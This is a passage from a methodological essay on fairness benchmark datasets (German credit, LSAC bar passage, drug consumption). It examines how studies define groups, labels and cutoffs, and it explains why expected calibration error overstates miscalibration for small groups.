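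The error has persisted since it was corrected, partly because software repeats it. In the toolkit AI Fairness 360, the loading code, *german dataset*, assigns "female" to code 2 and the unused fifth code, and "male" to the rest. *German Credit Data* in the R package fairml likewise has a "Gender" column, made by dropping marital status. A researcher who loads the data with either may never see the combined attribute. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as the protected attribute. Le Quy and colleagues separated sex from marital status in their survey of datasets and wrote that all studies used sex as the protected attribute.

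### Grouping borrowers by age

Some researchers and toolkits group these borrowers by age. Age is a better choice than sex because the file records it directly, in years, from 19 to 75 with a median of 33. There is no agreed cutoff. By default, AIF360 compares people under 25 with people aged 25 and over. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, also took the data from AIF360 but compared people outside the range from 25 to 60 with people inside it. Naming the toolkit is therefore not enough to identify the groups.

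About 5 percent of the borrowers are 60 or older, and defining the group as everyone outside 25 to 60 puts most of them together with people in their early twenties. If a model's scores are too low for the young borrowers and too high for the old ones, the errors can cancel and the combined group can look well calibrated. Using only the cutoff of 25 avoids this but makes the group smaller.

### The 85/15 split in Brahmbhatt and colleagues' study

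Brahmbhatt and colleagues write that they grouped the German borrowers by gender, with 85 percent in the larger group. The old sex coding gives 69 percent. Several details rule out that coding as the source of their groups:

- No combination of the four codes contains 15 percent of the borrowers. The nearest is codes 1 and 4, with 14.2 percent, and on the old list both of those are men.
- Their base rates do not fit. The old coding implies that about 65 percent of "women" and 72 percent of "men" had good loans, while Brahmbhatt and colleagues report 60 and 72 percent. With groups of 310 and 690, their rates would give about 683 good loans, but the file has 700. With groups of 150 and 850, they give 702, which is within rounding.
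- The 85 percent is unlikely to be a misprint. When they tuned ρ, the weight on the larger group, they tried values up to just above that group's share of each dataset. For German credit they went up to 0.9.

A split by age is the most likely explanation. The file has 369 people under 30, so a cutoff in the mid-twenties could leave about 150 in the younger group, and 25 is the usual choice. A much higher cutoff fits less well, since only 123 people are 50 or older. The paper does not define the groups, and these totals do not prove that it used age. Counting the borrowers under 25 in the raw file, and the good loans among them, would test this explanation.

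The "Gender" label may have come from earlier work. Brahmbhatt and colleagues followed the preprocessing of two other papers, and one of them, *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020), also lists "Gender" as the attribute for German credit without defining the groups. Brahmbhatt and colleagues' results for this dataset, including the 0.08 percent gain in accuracy, are not good evidence about calibration for women and men, because it is unclear what the two groups in the 15/85 split represent.

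### What the corrected file can and cannot fix

South German Credit gives the attributes their correct meanings, so a researcher can explain a model trained on it without describing bad credit records as good ones. It also documents the oversampling, which the old page did not mention. It still lacks the information that the original compilers discarded, including sex, the true loan amounts and the exact number of loans each borrower had had at the bank. For savings and property, the file combines "none" with "unknown", so some values are missing even though no cell is empty.

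The corrected file has been available since November 2019, but the old one is still online and in the toolkits. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* used the old file in 2022, and Elzayn and Goldin used it in January 2026. Elzayn and Goldin avoid the sex error because their protected attribute is age. The wrong labels do not affect their result either, because they were testing a mathematical relation between accuracy and fairness measures.

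For the same reason, older results that group borrowers by age do not need to be recalculated on the corrected file. The corrected file cannot fix results by sex, so an author can only rename the groups after the codes they contain, or repeat the experiment with age and state the cutoff and which group includes 25-year-olds.

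## Preparing the Law School data: several files under one name

In published experiments on the Law School dataset, the share of students who fail the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, is 5 percent, 11 percent or almost half, depending on the experiment. The students all come from one study, but the researchers kept different rows and seem to have used more than one definition of passing, so the dataset's name is not enough to identify the data.

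### The 1991 study

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a nonprofit that serves American law schools, followed students who started law school in fall 1991. Nobody had national figures to check rumors that very few graduates of color passed the bar. The main report is Wightman's *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (1998). Students answered a questionnaire about their background and goals, law schools supplied grades, and most state boards of bar examiners supplied results. LSAC followed graduates until they passed or for about two years, which covered five sittings of the exam.

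| Stage | Students |
|---|---|
| Entered law school in fall 1991 | about 40,000 |
| Returned the first questionnaire | 29,234 |
| Agreed to release their grades and bar results | 27,478 |
| Graduated before the study ended | 24,814 |
| Had a bar result on record | 23,103 |

Wightman gives final results by race for 23,086 people. The last column shows how many failures an analyst could expect in a random 30 percent test set.

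| Group | Examinees | Passed | Failures | Failures in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 96.7% | 641 | 192 |
| Black | 1,368 | 77.6% | 306 | 92 |
| Asian American | 961 | 91.9% | 78 | 23 |
| Hispanic | 520 | 89.0% | 57 | 17 |
| Mexican American | 398 | 88.4% | 46 | 14 |
| Other | 319 | 91.5% | 27 | 8 |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 79.7% | 26 | 8 |
| American Indian | 107 | 82.2% | 19 | 6 |
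| All | 23,086 | 94.8% | 1,200 | 360 |

The report gives the number of white students who passed as 18,664, but the table uses 18,644 because it fits both the stated percentage and the total. Wightman found no difference between men and women. A later analysis of the same study, Clydesdale's *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (2004), found a gap of 4 percentage points between students who started law school at 30 or older and those who started younger.

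Wightman pooled results from states with different standards, so a pass does not mean quite the same thing everywhere. Among people with similar law school grades and admission test (LSAT) scores, the chance of passing still varied by region. If two racial groups took the exam in different regions, a model that ignores location could be miscalibrated by race for that reason alone.

### Bar passage, grades and admission

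Most experiments on Law School predict bar passage, but some predict students' first-year grades. A grade is a number, so calibration means that students with a predicted grade of g earn g on average, and false positive rates are undefined unless someone picks a cutoff.

Other papers use a name that suggests a third task, predicting admission. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) lists "Law School Admissions" among its benchmarks. The LSAC study cannot be used to predict admission because everyone in it had already enrolled. A paper that predicts admission must therefore have used a file of applicants, and its results are not comparable with results on bar passage.

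Even the large files on bar passage have different failure rates. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, used 20,512 students, of whom 5 percent failed. Le Quy and colleagues used 20,798, of whom 11 percent failed. The extra 286 students could not account for the difference even if all of them had failed.

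The definition of passing is a more likely cause. In Le Quy and colleagues' file, 28 percent of non-white students and 8 percent of white students failed, about twice the final failure rates Wightman reported. A label that records only the first attempt would show higher failure rates, since Wightman found that every group's first-time pass rate was lower than its final one. Anyone with both files could test this by comparing the label columns.

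### Where the 1,823 rows came from

Brahmbhatt and colleagues call Law School a UCI dataset. They followed the preprocessing of two papers, one of which is *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020). Mandal and colleagues also used 1,823 students and 17 features, which they described as a "balanced subset". They had taken the file from GerryFair, a code repository that accompanies work on subgroup fairness by Michael Kearns and others.

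The same group explained the balancing in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). They wrote that the original data were so imbalanced that it was difficult to compare errors sensibly, so they discarded rows at random until the two outcomes were about equally common. They also listed Law School separately from the three datasets they took from UCI.

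The small file thus has the same target as the large ones, bar passage, and its labels are nearly balanced because of resampling. Kearns and colleagues list 2,053 students, 230 more than Mandal and colleagues. The removal of incomplete records may explain the difference, but neither paper mentions it.

Five percent of 20,512 is 1,026, almost exactly half of the sample of 2,053, so Kearns and colleagues probably kept nearly every student who failed and about one in 19 of those who passed.

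| Version | Rows | Label | Protected attribute | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wightman | 23,086 | Passed eventually | Race, sex | 95% |
| Antonucci and colleagues | 20,512 | Passed the bar | Two attributes | 95% |
| Le Quy and colleagues | 20,798 | Passed the bar, perhaps at the first attempt | Race, sex | 89% |
| Kearns and colleagues | 2,053 | Passed the bar | Race, income, age, sex | About half |
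| Mandal and colleagues | 1,823 | Passed the bar | White or not white | About half |
| Brahmbhatt and colleagues | 1,823 | Passed the bar | Sex | 53% |

### What accuracy misses when 95 percent pass

Predicting that everyone passes would be correct for 94.8 percent of Wightman's examinees. A model that instead predicted failure for 500 people, 300 of whom did fail, would be 95.2 percent accurate. If a fairness constraint then stopped it from predicting failure for anyone, its accuracy would drop by only 0.4 percentage points, although it would no longer identify anyone who fails.

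Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression had this problem. It was 90.7 percent accurate on a file where predicting a pass for everyone would be about 89 percent accurate. It correctly predicted failure for 53 percent of the non-white students who failed, but for only 11 percent of the white students who failed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on students who passed and its accuracy on students who failed, was 62.6 percent.

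The Brier score is not much more sensitive here. Giving all of Wightman's examinees a score of 0.948 yields a Brier score of 0.049, even though 0.948 is 17 percentage points too high for Black examinees. Giving each racial group its own pass rate as its score removes that error but lowers the Brier score only to 0.047. On the large file, an analyst has to report calibration separately for each group, because neither overall measure would reveal a serious error in a small group.

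Those separate figures are based on few people. Examinees not recorded as white make up 16 percent of the total but 47 percent of the failures. A test set of 30 percent would contain about 92 Black students and about six American Indian students who failed. If the scores are divided into ten bins, several bins will contain no American Indian students who failed.

Merging the smaller groups into "not white", as Mandal and colleagues did, gives a larger sample but can hide errors. The merged group combines Black examinees, 22 percent of whom failed, with Asian American examinees, 8 percent of whom failed. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can among the German borrowers outside the ages of 25 to 60.

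Balancing the file solves the problem with accuracy because predicting that everyone passes is right only about half the time when about half the students fail. A constraint that damages the model then produces a visible loss in accuracy. Mandal and colleagues reported that their method lowered accuracy by at most 5 to 10 percent on their four datasets. On the large file, losing even one percentage point could leave a model less accurate than predicting a pass for everyone. Accuracy losses on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

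### Calibration on the balanced file

The balanced file has an artificial base rate, as German credit does, but here the real one is available. Under the same assumption about the sampling, the German credit correction becomes

real odds of passing = odds in the balanced file × (0.948 / 0.052) / (0.532 / 0.468).

The correction multiplies the odds by about 16. For a model that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced file, it gives these results:

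| Score for passing | Real chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 |

A cutoff of 0.5 on the balanced file would therefore label a student as likely to fail even if the student had a 93 percent chance of passing. This did not matter for Kearns and colleagues because they were studying how an algorithm behaves and treated each dataset as if it were the whole population.

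As with the German credit data, the sampling also changes the target for proportional equality. In Wightman's figures, 97 percent of white examinees and 85 percent of all others passed, a ratio of 1.13. If an analyst kept every failure and an equal number of randomly chosen passes, the pass rates would be about 61 and 24 percent, a ratio of about 2.5.

Brahmbhatt and colleagues say they grouped students by sex, and their figures fit that. By the same calculation, grouping by race would put about 31 percent of a balanced file in the smaller group, with those very different pass rates. They report 46 percent, with pass rates of 51 and 55 percent.

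The correction also shows that Brahmbhatt and colleagues' test was easy. It changes the base rates by sex from 51 and 55 percent to about 94.4 and 95.2 percent, which is consistent with Wightman's finding of no difference between men and women. Even in the balanced file, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. Group calibration and equal error rates barely conflict when base rates are this close, so results by sex on this dataset are little evidence of how a method handles that conflict. This includes the 0.94 percent loss of accuracy they report for their best-calibrated model. Grouping the same students by race would have been a much harder test.

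### Students without an outcome

Only about 58 percent of the 1991 entering class have a known bar result. Some students did not join the study, and 2,664 of those who agreed to release their records had not graduated when the study ended. Another 1,711 graduated but have no known result.

Many of the 1,711 may never have taken the exam, but some probably failed it. Fourteen of the 50 jurisdictions declined to provide results, so LSAC relied on law schools and on published lists that named only people who had passed. If all 1,711 had failed, the overall pass rate would be 88 percent instead of 95. Wightman considers the bias small, since only 967 students' results came from the lists alone. But with only 1,200 recorded failures, even 100 missing ones would raise the total by 8 percent, and if half of them were Black, the pass rate for Black examinees would fall from 77.6 to 74.9 percent.

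The Law School data omits rejected applicants, as German credit does, and better records would not solve this problem. Law schools consider more than grades and test scores, so someone admitted with a low LSAT score probably had other strengths that the file does not record, such as a persuasive recommendation. Applicants with the same score whom every school rejected never had the chance to take the bar exam, and they might have passed it less often. If so, a model trained on this file would overestimate the chances that applicants with low scores would pass.

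The error could also differ by race if schools selected students differently within each group. Wightman found that students of color entered with significantly lower LSAT scores and college grades than white students, and many schools had admission programs that also considered other factors. Results on this dataset therefore cannot show that a model would be fair if used for admissions.

### Naming the version

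The row count helps identify the data, but the 1,823-row file can be grouped by race or by sex, and two files of about 20,500 rows have very different failure rates. A paper also needs to state the source repository, the label, the share of students who pass and any resampling. For the 1,823-row file, one sentence is enough: "LSAC bar passage data from the GerryFair repository, 1,823 students after random downsampling, 53 percent passing, grouped by sex."

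For the large files, the paper should also specify whether passing means at the first attempt or eventually, and list the inputs, especially law school grades if they are included. Wightman found that these grades and LSAT scores were the strongest predictors of passing, but law school grades are not available at the time of admission. Publishing the processed file removes any remaining doubt, because other analysts can then count the rows and failures directly. Antonucci and colleagues published theirs along with their preprocessing scripts.

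## Preparing the drug-consumption data: choosing a drug, a cutoff and a group

Papers on the drug-consumption data use the same 1,885 people, so they avoid the confusion over files that affects Law School, but they differ in what they predict. The file records how recently each person used each of 18 drugs. The researcher has to choose a drug, a cutoff for how recent the use must be, and a protected attribute. The resulting base rate can range from under 1 percent to almost 99 percent.

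### The survey and its invented drug

Elaine Fehrman of Rampton Hospital in England collected the data through an anonymous online survey between March 2011 and March 2012. Fehrman, Mirkes and colleagues (2015) describe the survey in *The Five Factor Model of personality and evaluation of drug consumption risk*. Fehrman used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, and reached 2,051 adults. She removed 166 who failed an attention check in the middle of the questionnaire. The remaining 1,885 participants include 943 men and 942 women, and 85 percent live in the United Kingdom or the United States.

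Each row gives the person's age band, sex, education, country and ethnicity, along with personality scores for neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness, impulsivity and sensation seeking. The drugs range from heroin and crack to caffeine and chocolate. For each drug, people answered that they had never used it, had used it over a decade ago, or had used it in the last decade, year, month, week or day.

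The survey also asked about Semeron, a drug that does not exist, to catch people who overstate their drug use. Nine of the 166 people Fehrman removed had claimed to use it. Eight others who claimed it are still in the public file, according to the counts on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page, *Drug Consumption (Quantified)* (2016). The rate of false claims was 5.4 percent among people who failed the attention check and 0.4 percent among everyone else, so carelessness probably explains many of them. Eight people make little difference to a model of cannabis use, but they could matter in a model of past-week crack use, which only 11 people reported. Dropping the eight leaves 1,877 rows.

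The public file stores every input as a decimal number, such as 0.48246 for women and −0.31685 for white respondents, so analysts need the code list to form groups. The ethnicity codes have no natural order, and splitting them at zero would put white, Black and Asian respondents in the same group.

### Choosing a drug and a cutoff

Six cutoffs can split the seven possible answers into users and non-users, which makes 108 yes-or-no tasks for the 18 drugs. Fehrman and colleagues used four of these cutoffs. The table adds a fifth, whether someone has ever used the drug, using the counts on the UCI page.

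| Percentage who used | Ever | Past decade | Past year | Past month | Past week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 98.6 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 88.0 |
| Cannabis | 78.1 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 41.8 | 34.4 |
| Cocaine | 44.9 | 36.4 | 22.1 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| LSD | 43.3 | 29.5 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Heroin | 14.9 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The cutoff alone does not define the task, because base rates vary widely by drug. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) separates people who used a drug in the last year from those who did not. At that cutoff, the base rate is 4 percent for crack and 98 percent for chocolate. With base rates this extreme, as on the large Law School files, a classifier can be highly accurate by predicting the same outcome for everyone. For example, predicting that nobody used cocaine in the past week is right 97 percent of the time.

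Some researchers choose the cutoff because it suits the model. *fairml* (2023), a paper on the R package fairml, first models LSD use in four levels and predicts it poorly. Merging everyone who has ever used LSD into one class gives 816 users and 1,069 non-users. With these more balanced classes, recall (the share of a class that the model correctly identifies) rises sharply. But 259 of the 816 users last took LSD more than ten years before the survey, and Fehrman and colleagues point out that such a person would not count as a drug user in most applications.

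### Three published versions

Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, predict whether someone used cannabis in the past year, as 53 percent of respondents did. Their groups are people with and without a college degree. By the UCI counts, 45 percent of respondents have a university degree, or 60 percent if professional certificates count, so even "college degree" needs a definition. Denis and colleagues also use a version with four levels of cannabis use, which *Set to Be Fair* later adopted.

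In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) study how an attacker could make a model unfair by adding corrupted training data. They predict whether someone has ever used cocaine, as 45 percent of the people in the dataset have, and compare men with women. Their inputs include each row's ID number, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists as for reference only. If the IDs follow the order of recruitment, people with neighboring numbers may know each other and have similar habits. The ID could then improve predictions for people in the dataset but be useless for anyone new.

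Brahmbhatt and colleagues predict whether someone is "a drug consumer or not" and group people by race, but they do not name a drug or a cutoff. The phrase cannot cover all 18 drugs, because at least 98 percent of respondents have used caffeine. The base rates in the paper are lower, at 83 percent for the smaller group and 79 percent for the larger one. If the groups are white respondents and everyone else, and the rates describe the whole dataset, between 1,488 and 1,504 people have the outcome.

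Lifetime cannabis use comes close, at 1,472 people. With a single drug and cutoff, only never having used ketamine and having eaten chocolate in the past week fall inside the range, and each happens to describe 1,490 people. Never having used ketamine seems likelier, and it would match the same paper's COMPAS data, where the favorable outcome appears to be coded as 1. A combination of several illegal drugs could also fit, so it is unclear which outcome the paper's results on this dataset refer to, including the 1.08 percent loss of accuracy for the best-calibrated model.

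This vagueness predates the paper. The UCI page describes the task as classifying the "type of drug consumer", and the same phrase appears in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, whose preprocessing Brahmbhatt and colleagues followed, and in *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023). Readers can sometimes identify the drug from the published class sizes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes the label only as frequency of drug consumption, but its three classes contain 21.9, 25.1 and 52.9 percent of respondents. These match the shares who never used cannabis, last used it more than a year ago, and used it in the past year.

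### How far the gap between groups moves

Race is a common choice of protected attribute for this dataset and a poor one. The file has 1,720 white respondents, 91 percent of the total, and 165 others:

| Ethnicity | People |
|---|---|
| Other | 63 |
| Black | 33 |
| Asian | 26 |
| Mixed white and Asian | 20 |
| Mixed white and Black | 20 |
| Mixed Black and Asian | 3 |

Fehrman and colleagues wrote that these small numbers preclude "any analyses involving racial categories". Merging all six groups can hide errors, as it can in the Law School data, and the merged group still has only 165 people. A test set of one-eighth of the file would contain about 21 of them. The four-percentage-point gap that Brahmbhatt and colleagues report amounts to about seven of the 165.

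The gap between men and women is much larger, at least for cannabis. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (2021) divides cannabis use into five classes by recency and compares a random woman with a random man. One sex is 35 percentage points more likely than the other to be in the more recent class, but the paper does not identify which.

Since the two groups are almost exactly the same size, this figure can be converted into an average difference in base rates. Five classes have four possible cutoffs between them, and

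pairwise gap = sum over cutoffs of (difference in base rates at the cutoff × combined share of the two neighboring classes).

The combined shares are 0.47, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.42, which add up to about 1.43. Dividing 0.35 by 1.43 gives a weighted average difference of about 25 percentage points. If the difference at the one-year cutoff is close to this average, about 65 percent of one sex and 41 percent of the other used cannabis in the past year.

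The ratio of base rates would then be about 1.6, compared with 1.05 in Brahmbhatt and colleagues' version by race. Some of the difference may come from the choice of drug, since theirs is unknown. But the version by race, like Law School by sex, is a much easier test of whether a method can reconcile calibration with equal error rates. Other drugs besides cannabis may also show large differences between groups. In *fairml*'s model of LSD use without the fairness constraint, age, sex and race account for about 85 percent of the variation the model explains.

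With 108 tasks and five demographic attributes, a researcher has 540 combinations to choose from, and more if categories can be merged in different ways. Someone who tries several and publishes only the best result can make almost any method look good. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the drug, cutoff and groups before training a model, or by reporting every combination they tried.

### Volunteers and what they reported

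The respondents are not a random sample of any population. The archive record, *Drug consumption, collected online March 2011 to March 2012, English-speaking countries* (Fehrman and Egan, 2016), lists the response rate as unknown and defines the population as current and former drug consumers. Fehrman and colleagues say that the survey overrepresents users of illegal drugs. Respondents also differed from the general population in personality, averaging 59.6 for neuroticism and 43.9 for conscientiousness on a scale where the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

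A score calibrated on these volunteers need not be calibrated for anyone else. If joining the survey depended only on the inputs, such as age and education, the best possible score would still be correct for people who stayed away. The difficulty arises when drug use itself makes people more likely to join, which is plausible when drug users invite their friends. Suppose that, among people with the same inputs, users are r times as likely to join as non-users. Then

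real odds of use = odds in the file / r.

The German credit data needs a similar correction, but the bank's sampling plausibly affected every group equally. In the drug-consumption data, r could differ between groups. If it were 2 for graduates and 4 for everyone else, a score of 0.50 that was calibrated for both groups in the survey would correspond to a real rate outside the survey of 33 percent for graduates and 20 percent for the others.

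*fairml* says people may have failed to enroll or refused to answer because of their age, sex or race, and suggests sampling weights as a remedy. Weights can make the sample resemble the population in age or education, but they cannot correct for drug users' greater willingness to take part without reliable figures on drug use in each group.

The outcome is also self-reported. The Semeron question identifies some people who exaggerate, but the survey has no equivalent check for people who hide their drug use. Anonymity should have reduced the incentive to lie, but not removed it. If women who use cocaine are less willing to admit it than men who do, a score calibrated to reported use will understate actual use more for women than for men. Unequal policing causes the same problem in the COMPAS data.

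### What the prediction would be for

COMPAS and German credit come from decisions that a court and a bank made. The drug survey was a study of how personality relates to drug use, and nobody used its answers to decide anything about the respondents. Papers that use the data for fairness experiments mostly don't specify what decision the predictions would inform.

*Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* suggests that a security firm might predict cannabis use among job applicants. A false positive would deny a non-user a job, while a false negative would lead the firm to hire someone it wanted to avoid. If a clinic used the same score to offer support, a false positive would mean an unnecessary conversation, while a false negative would leave someone without help. The person being assessed is therefore harmed more by a false positive at the firm and by a false negative at the clinic.

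Without a decision in mind, it is unclear how harmful each error is, and we cannot judge how much calibration to give up for equal error rates. It is particularly hard to see who would need to predict whether a person has ever tried cocaine. Even the security firm could not rely on a model trained on this survey, because job applicants have a strong reason to present themselves as conscientious and the anonymous volunteers did not.

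### The case for the dataset

The data are openly licensed for sharing and adaptation, and the study had ethics approval. The UCI page lists the meaning of every code and how many people have it, so the groups are much easier to reconstruct than those in German credit. Fehrman, Egan and Mirkes (2019) also published a version with the original values as *Drug consumption database*, and Fehrman, Egan and colleagues (2020) wrote a book about the survey, *Personality Traits and Drug Consumption*. The documentation has small mistakes that don't change the data. For instance, the UCI page describes the LSD column as alcohol consumption, and the 2015 paper's written definition of weekly use omits daily users, although its counts include them.

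The dataset also lets researchers study fairness outside credit and crime, and its outcomes are reasonably predictable. Fehrman and colleagues correctly identified more than 75 percent of users and more than 75 percent of non-users for cannabis, LSD and several other drugs.

The main advantage of the drug-consumption dataset is that it records 18 outcomes for the same people, each with several possible cutoffs. A researcher can keep the inputs and groups fixed and change only the outcome, which the other three datasets allow only to a limited extent. For example, moving the cutoff for cannabis from lifetime use to use in the past day lowers the base rate from 78 to 25 percent. The dataset includes more than 900 men and more than 900 women, and comparing them at each cutoff would show how a calibration method responds as base rates change.

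## Measuring calibration when a group is small

Once an analyst has prepared a dataset and defined its groups, the next task is to measure how well a model's scores are calibrated in each group. Most papers use the ECE, often with ten score bins of equal width:

ECE = sum over bins of (people in bin / all people) × |observed frequency − average score|.

An ECE of 0.05 means that the scores are off by five percentage points on average.

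### Pooled error and error by group

Suppose a model gives only three different scores, so each score has its own bin. The table shows how many people at each score have the outcome.

| Score | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 of 160 (17.5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 0.5 | 36 of 80 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 0.7 | 52 of 80 (65%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

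In the last column, the observed frequency equals the score in every row, so the pooled ECE is zero. The ECE of each group is not:

larger group: (160/320) × 0.025 + (80/320) × 0.05 + (80/320) × 0.05 = 0.0375

smaller group: (40/80) × 0.10 + (20/80) × 0.20 + (20/80) × 0.20 = 0.15

The scores are too high for the larger group and too low for the smaller one, and the two errors cancel in the pooled figures. The more the groups differ in size, the easier it is to hide a large error in the smaller one. With the 85/15 split in the German credit data, an error of 3 points in the larger group cancels an error of 17 points in the smaller group.

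If the pooled and group ECEs use the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the group ECEs weighted by group size, which is 0.06 here. A published pooled figure is therefore only a lower limit on that average. Brahmbhatt and colleagues trained models with separate penalties for each group, but the ECE they define and report covers everyone together, so it does not show how well either group was calibrated.

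Their ECE can also miss miscalibration because it uses the model's confidence in the more likely outcome instead of the score itself. A score of 0.2 becomes a confidence of 0.8 that the outcome will not occur. Suppose 100 people score 0.8 and 70 of them have the outcome, while another 100 score 0.2 and 10 of them have it. Every score is 10 percentage points too high. But all 200 predictions have a confidence of 0.8, and 70 + 90 = 160 of them, or 80 percent, are correct, so this version of the ECE is zero. Binning the score itself is safer for a risk score.

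Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. In a bin from 0.4 to 0.5, for example, the scores near 0.4 may be too low and those near 0.5 too high without affecting the ECE.

### Why a small group looks worse calibrated

In a small sample, chance usually raises the ECE more than cancellation lowers it. For example, a bin might hold two people whose score of 0.5 is exactly right. Half the time, one of them has the outcome and the gap between the score and the observed rate is zero. Otherwise, both or neither have it and the gap is 0.5. The average gap is therefore 0.25, even though the score is perfect. Because the ECE uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins.

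For a calibrated score of p and a bin of m people, the average gap due to chance is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m).

Even if a score is perfectly calibrated, the observed outcome rate will usually differ from it by chance. The average absolute difference is about 0.04 for 100 people with a score of 0.5, and it halves when the number of people quadruples. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these absolute differences, so if two groups are equally well calibrated, the smaller one will tend to have the higher ECE.

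Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with samples of 200 and 15 bins, and the ECE was consistently large. They found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a calibration method works. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, described the consequence for fairness research, which routinely compares groups of different sizes. An analyst can easily conclude that a model is worse calibrated for a minority when the groups differ only in size.

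### How many people are in the test groups

Brahmbhatt and colleagues split each dataset 6:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so one person in eight is in the test set. The table applies that split to the group shares and base rates they report. The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the smaller German group is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 19), or 11 percentage points. The last two columns give the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have with ten equal-width bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

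| Dataset | People in test set | In smaller group | Standard error, whole smaller group | Standard error, one-tenth of it | ECE of a perfect model, smaller group | ECE of a perfect model, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 660 | 264 | 3 points | 9 points | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Law School | 228 | 105 | 5 points | 15 points | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| German credit | 125 | 19 | 11 points | 36 points | 0.21 | 0.10 |
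| Drug consumption | 236 | 21 | 8 points | 26 points | 0.20 | 0.07 |

On German credit and drug consumption, the smaller group would have an ECE two to three times that of the larger group even if the model were perfectly calibrated for both. With 19 people in ten bins, each bin holds about two, and the observed frequency for two people can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Real scores usually fall into fewer bins, which lowers all these ECE values, but the difference between the groups remains.

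Even before binning, a group of 19 people gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If 60 percent of them repaid their loans, a 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 38 to 82 percent. For the drug-consumption group, with a rate of 83 percent, it runs from about 67 to 99 percent.

Roelofs and colleagues also simulated how large an error must be for a test to detect it. With fewer than 500 people, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting a 2-point error required more than 10,000 people. All eight test groups here have fewer than 500 people. A test on COMPAS or Law School can detect a large error in one group, but a test on either of the other two datasets can barely do so for the smaller group.

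Brahmbhatt and colleagues averaged over random seeds, which smooths out variation between training runs, but if the test set stays the same, every run is still evaluated on the same 19 people. They also computed the ECE on the test set after each of 500 passes through the training data and reported the best values. Picking the lowest of many noisy measurements makes the reported error too low, and there is no simple way to tell how much of the upward bias this offsets.

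### Fewer bins and corrected estimates

Using fewer bins reduces the chance error, by about half when going from ten to two, but wider bins hide more of the real error. Putting equal numbers of people in each bin also helps. Roelofs and colleagues found such bins consistently less biased than bins of equal width, at least for image classifiers whose scores were mostly near 1. They suggest adding equal-count bins as long as the observed frequency keeps rising with the score.

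The choice of estimator can affect which recalibration method appears best. Roelofs and colleagues identified the best method for each of ten image models by fitting smooth curves to the data. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method for three of the models, and choosing by their own estimator did so for seven.

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the gap that chance would produce. In a bin of m people with observed frequency f, it subtracts f(1 − f)/(m − 1) from the squared gap. If six of ten people with a score of 0.5 have the outcome, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.027, so the estimate is −0.017. A negative value means the gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) states that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

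Petersen and colleagues combined this correction with an adaptive number of bins, each containing at least ten people. In their simulations, the combination had less bias than either technique alone. Under the ten-person rule, the German credit group of 19 gets one bin and the drug-consumption group of 21 gets two.

Two estimators from 2026 avoid fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort people by score and multiply each person's error, the outcome minus the score, by the next person's error. Neighbors have nearly the same score, so miscalibration pushes both errors in the same direction and makes the products positive on average, while the products of chance errors average to zero. The average product estimates the squared calibration error and on average does not overestimate it. The estimate is still very noisy in a small group. For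 19 people with calibrated, evenly spread scores, its standard deviation is about 0.04, as large as the squared calibration error of a model whose every score is off by 20 percentage points.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error by recalibrating the scores on part of the test data and measuring how much this improves predictions for the remaining people. A poor recalibration biases the estimate downward instead of upward. They compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers with realistic simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that recalibrated and measured on the same people overestimated the average absolute error in 69 to 98 percent of the tests. The versions that measured on held-out people did so in 13 to 34 percent.

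The ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was nevertheless about as accurate as their default method for that measure. Their smallest test set had 915 people, more than any of the four test sets here, so the newer estimators are still unproven on groups of 20. Chatterjee and Barber also explain that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every model, however large the sample, without some assumption about how smoothly the error varies with the score.

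### Averages, regression and intervals

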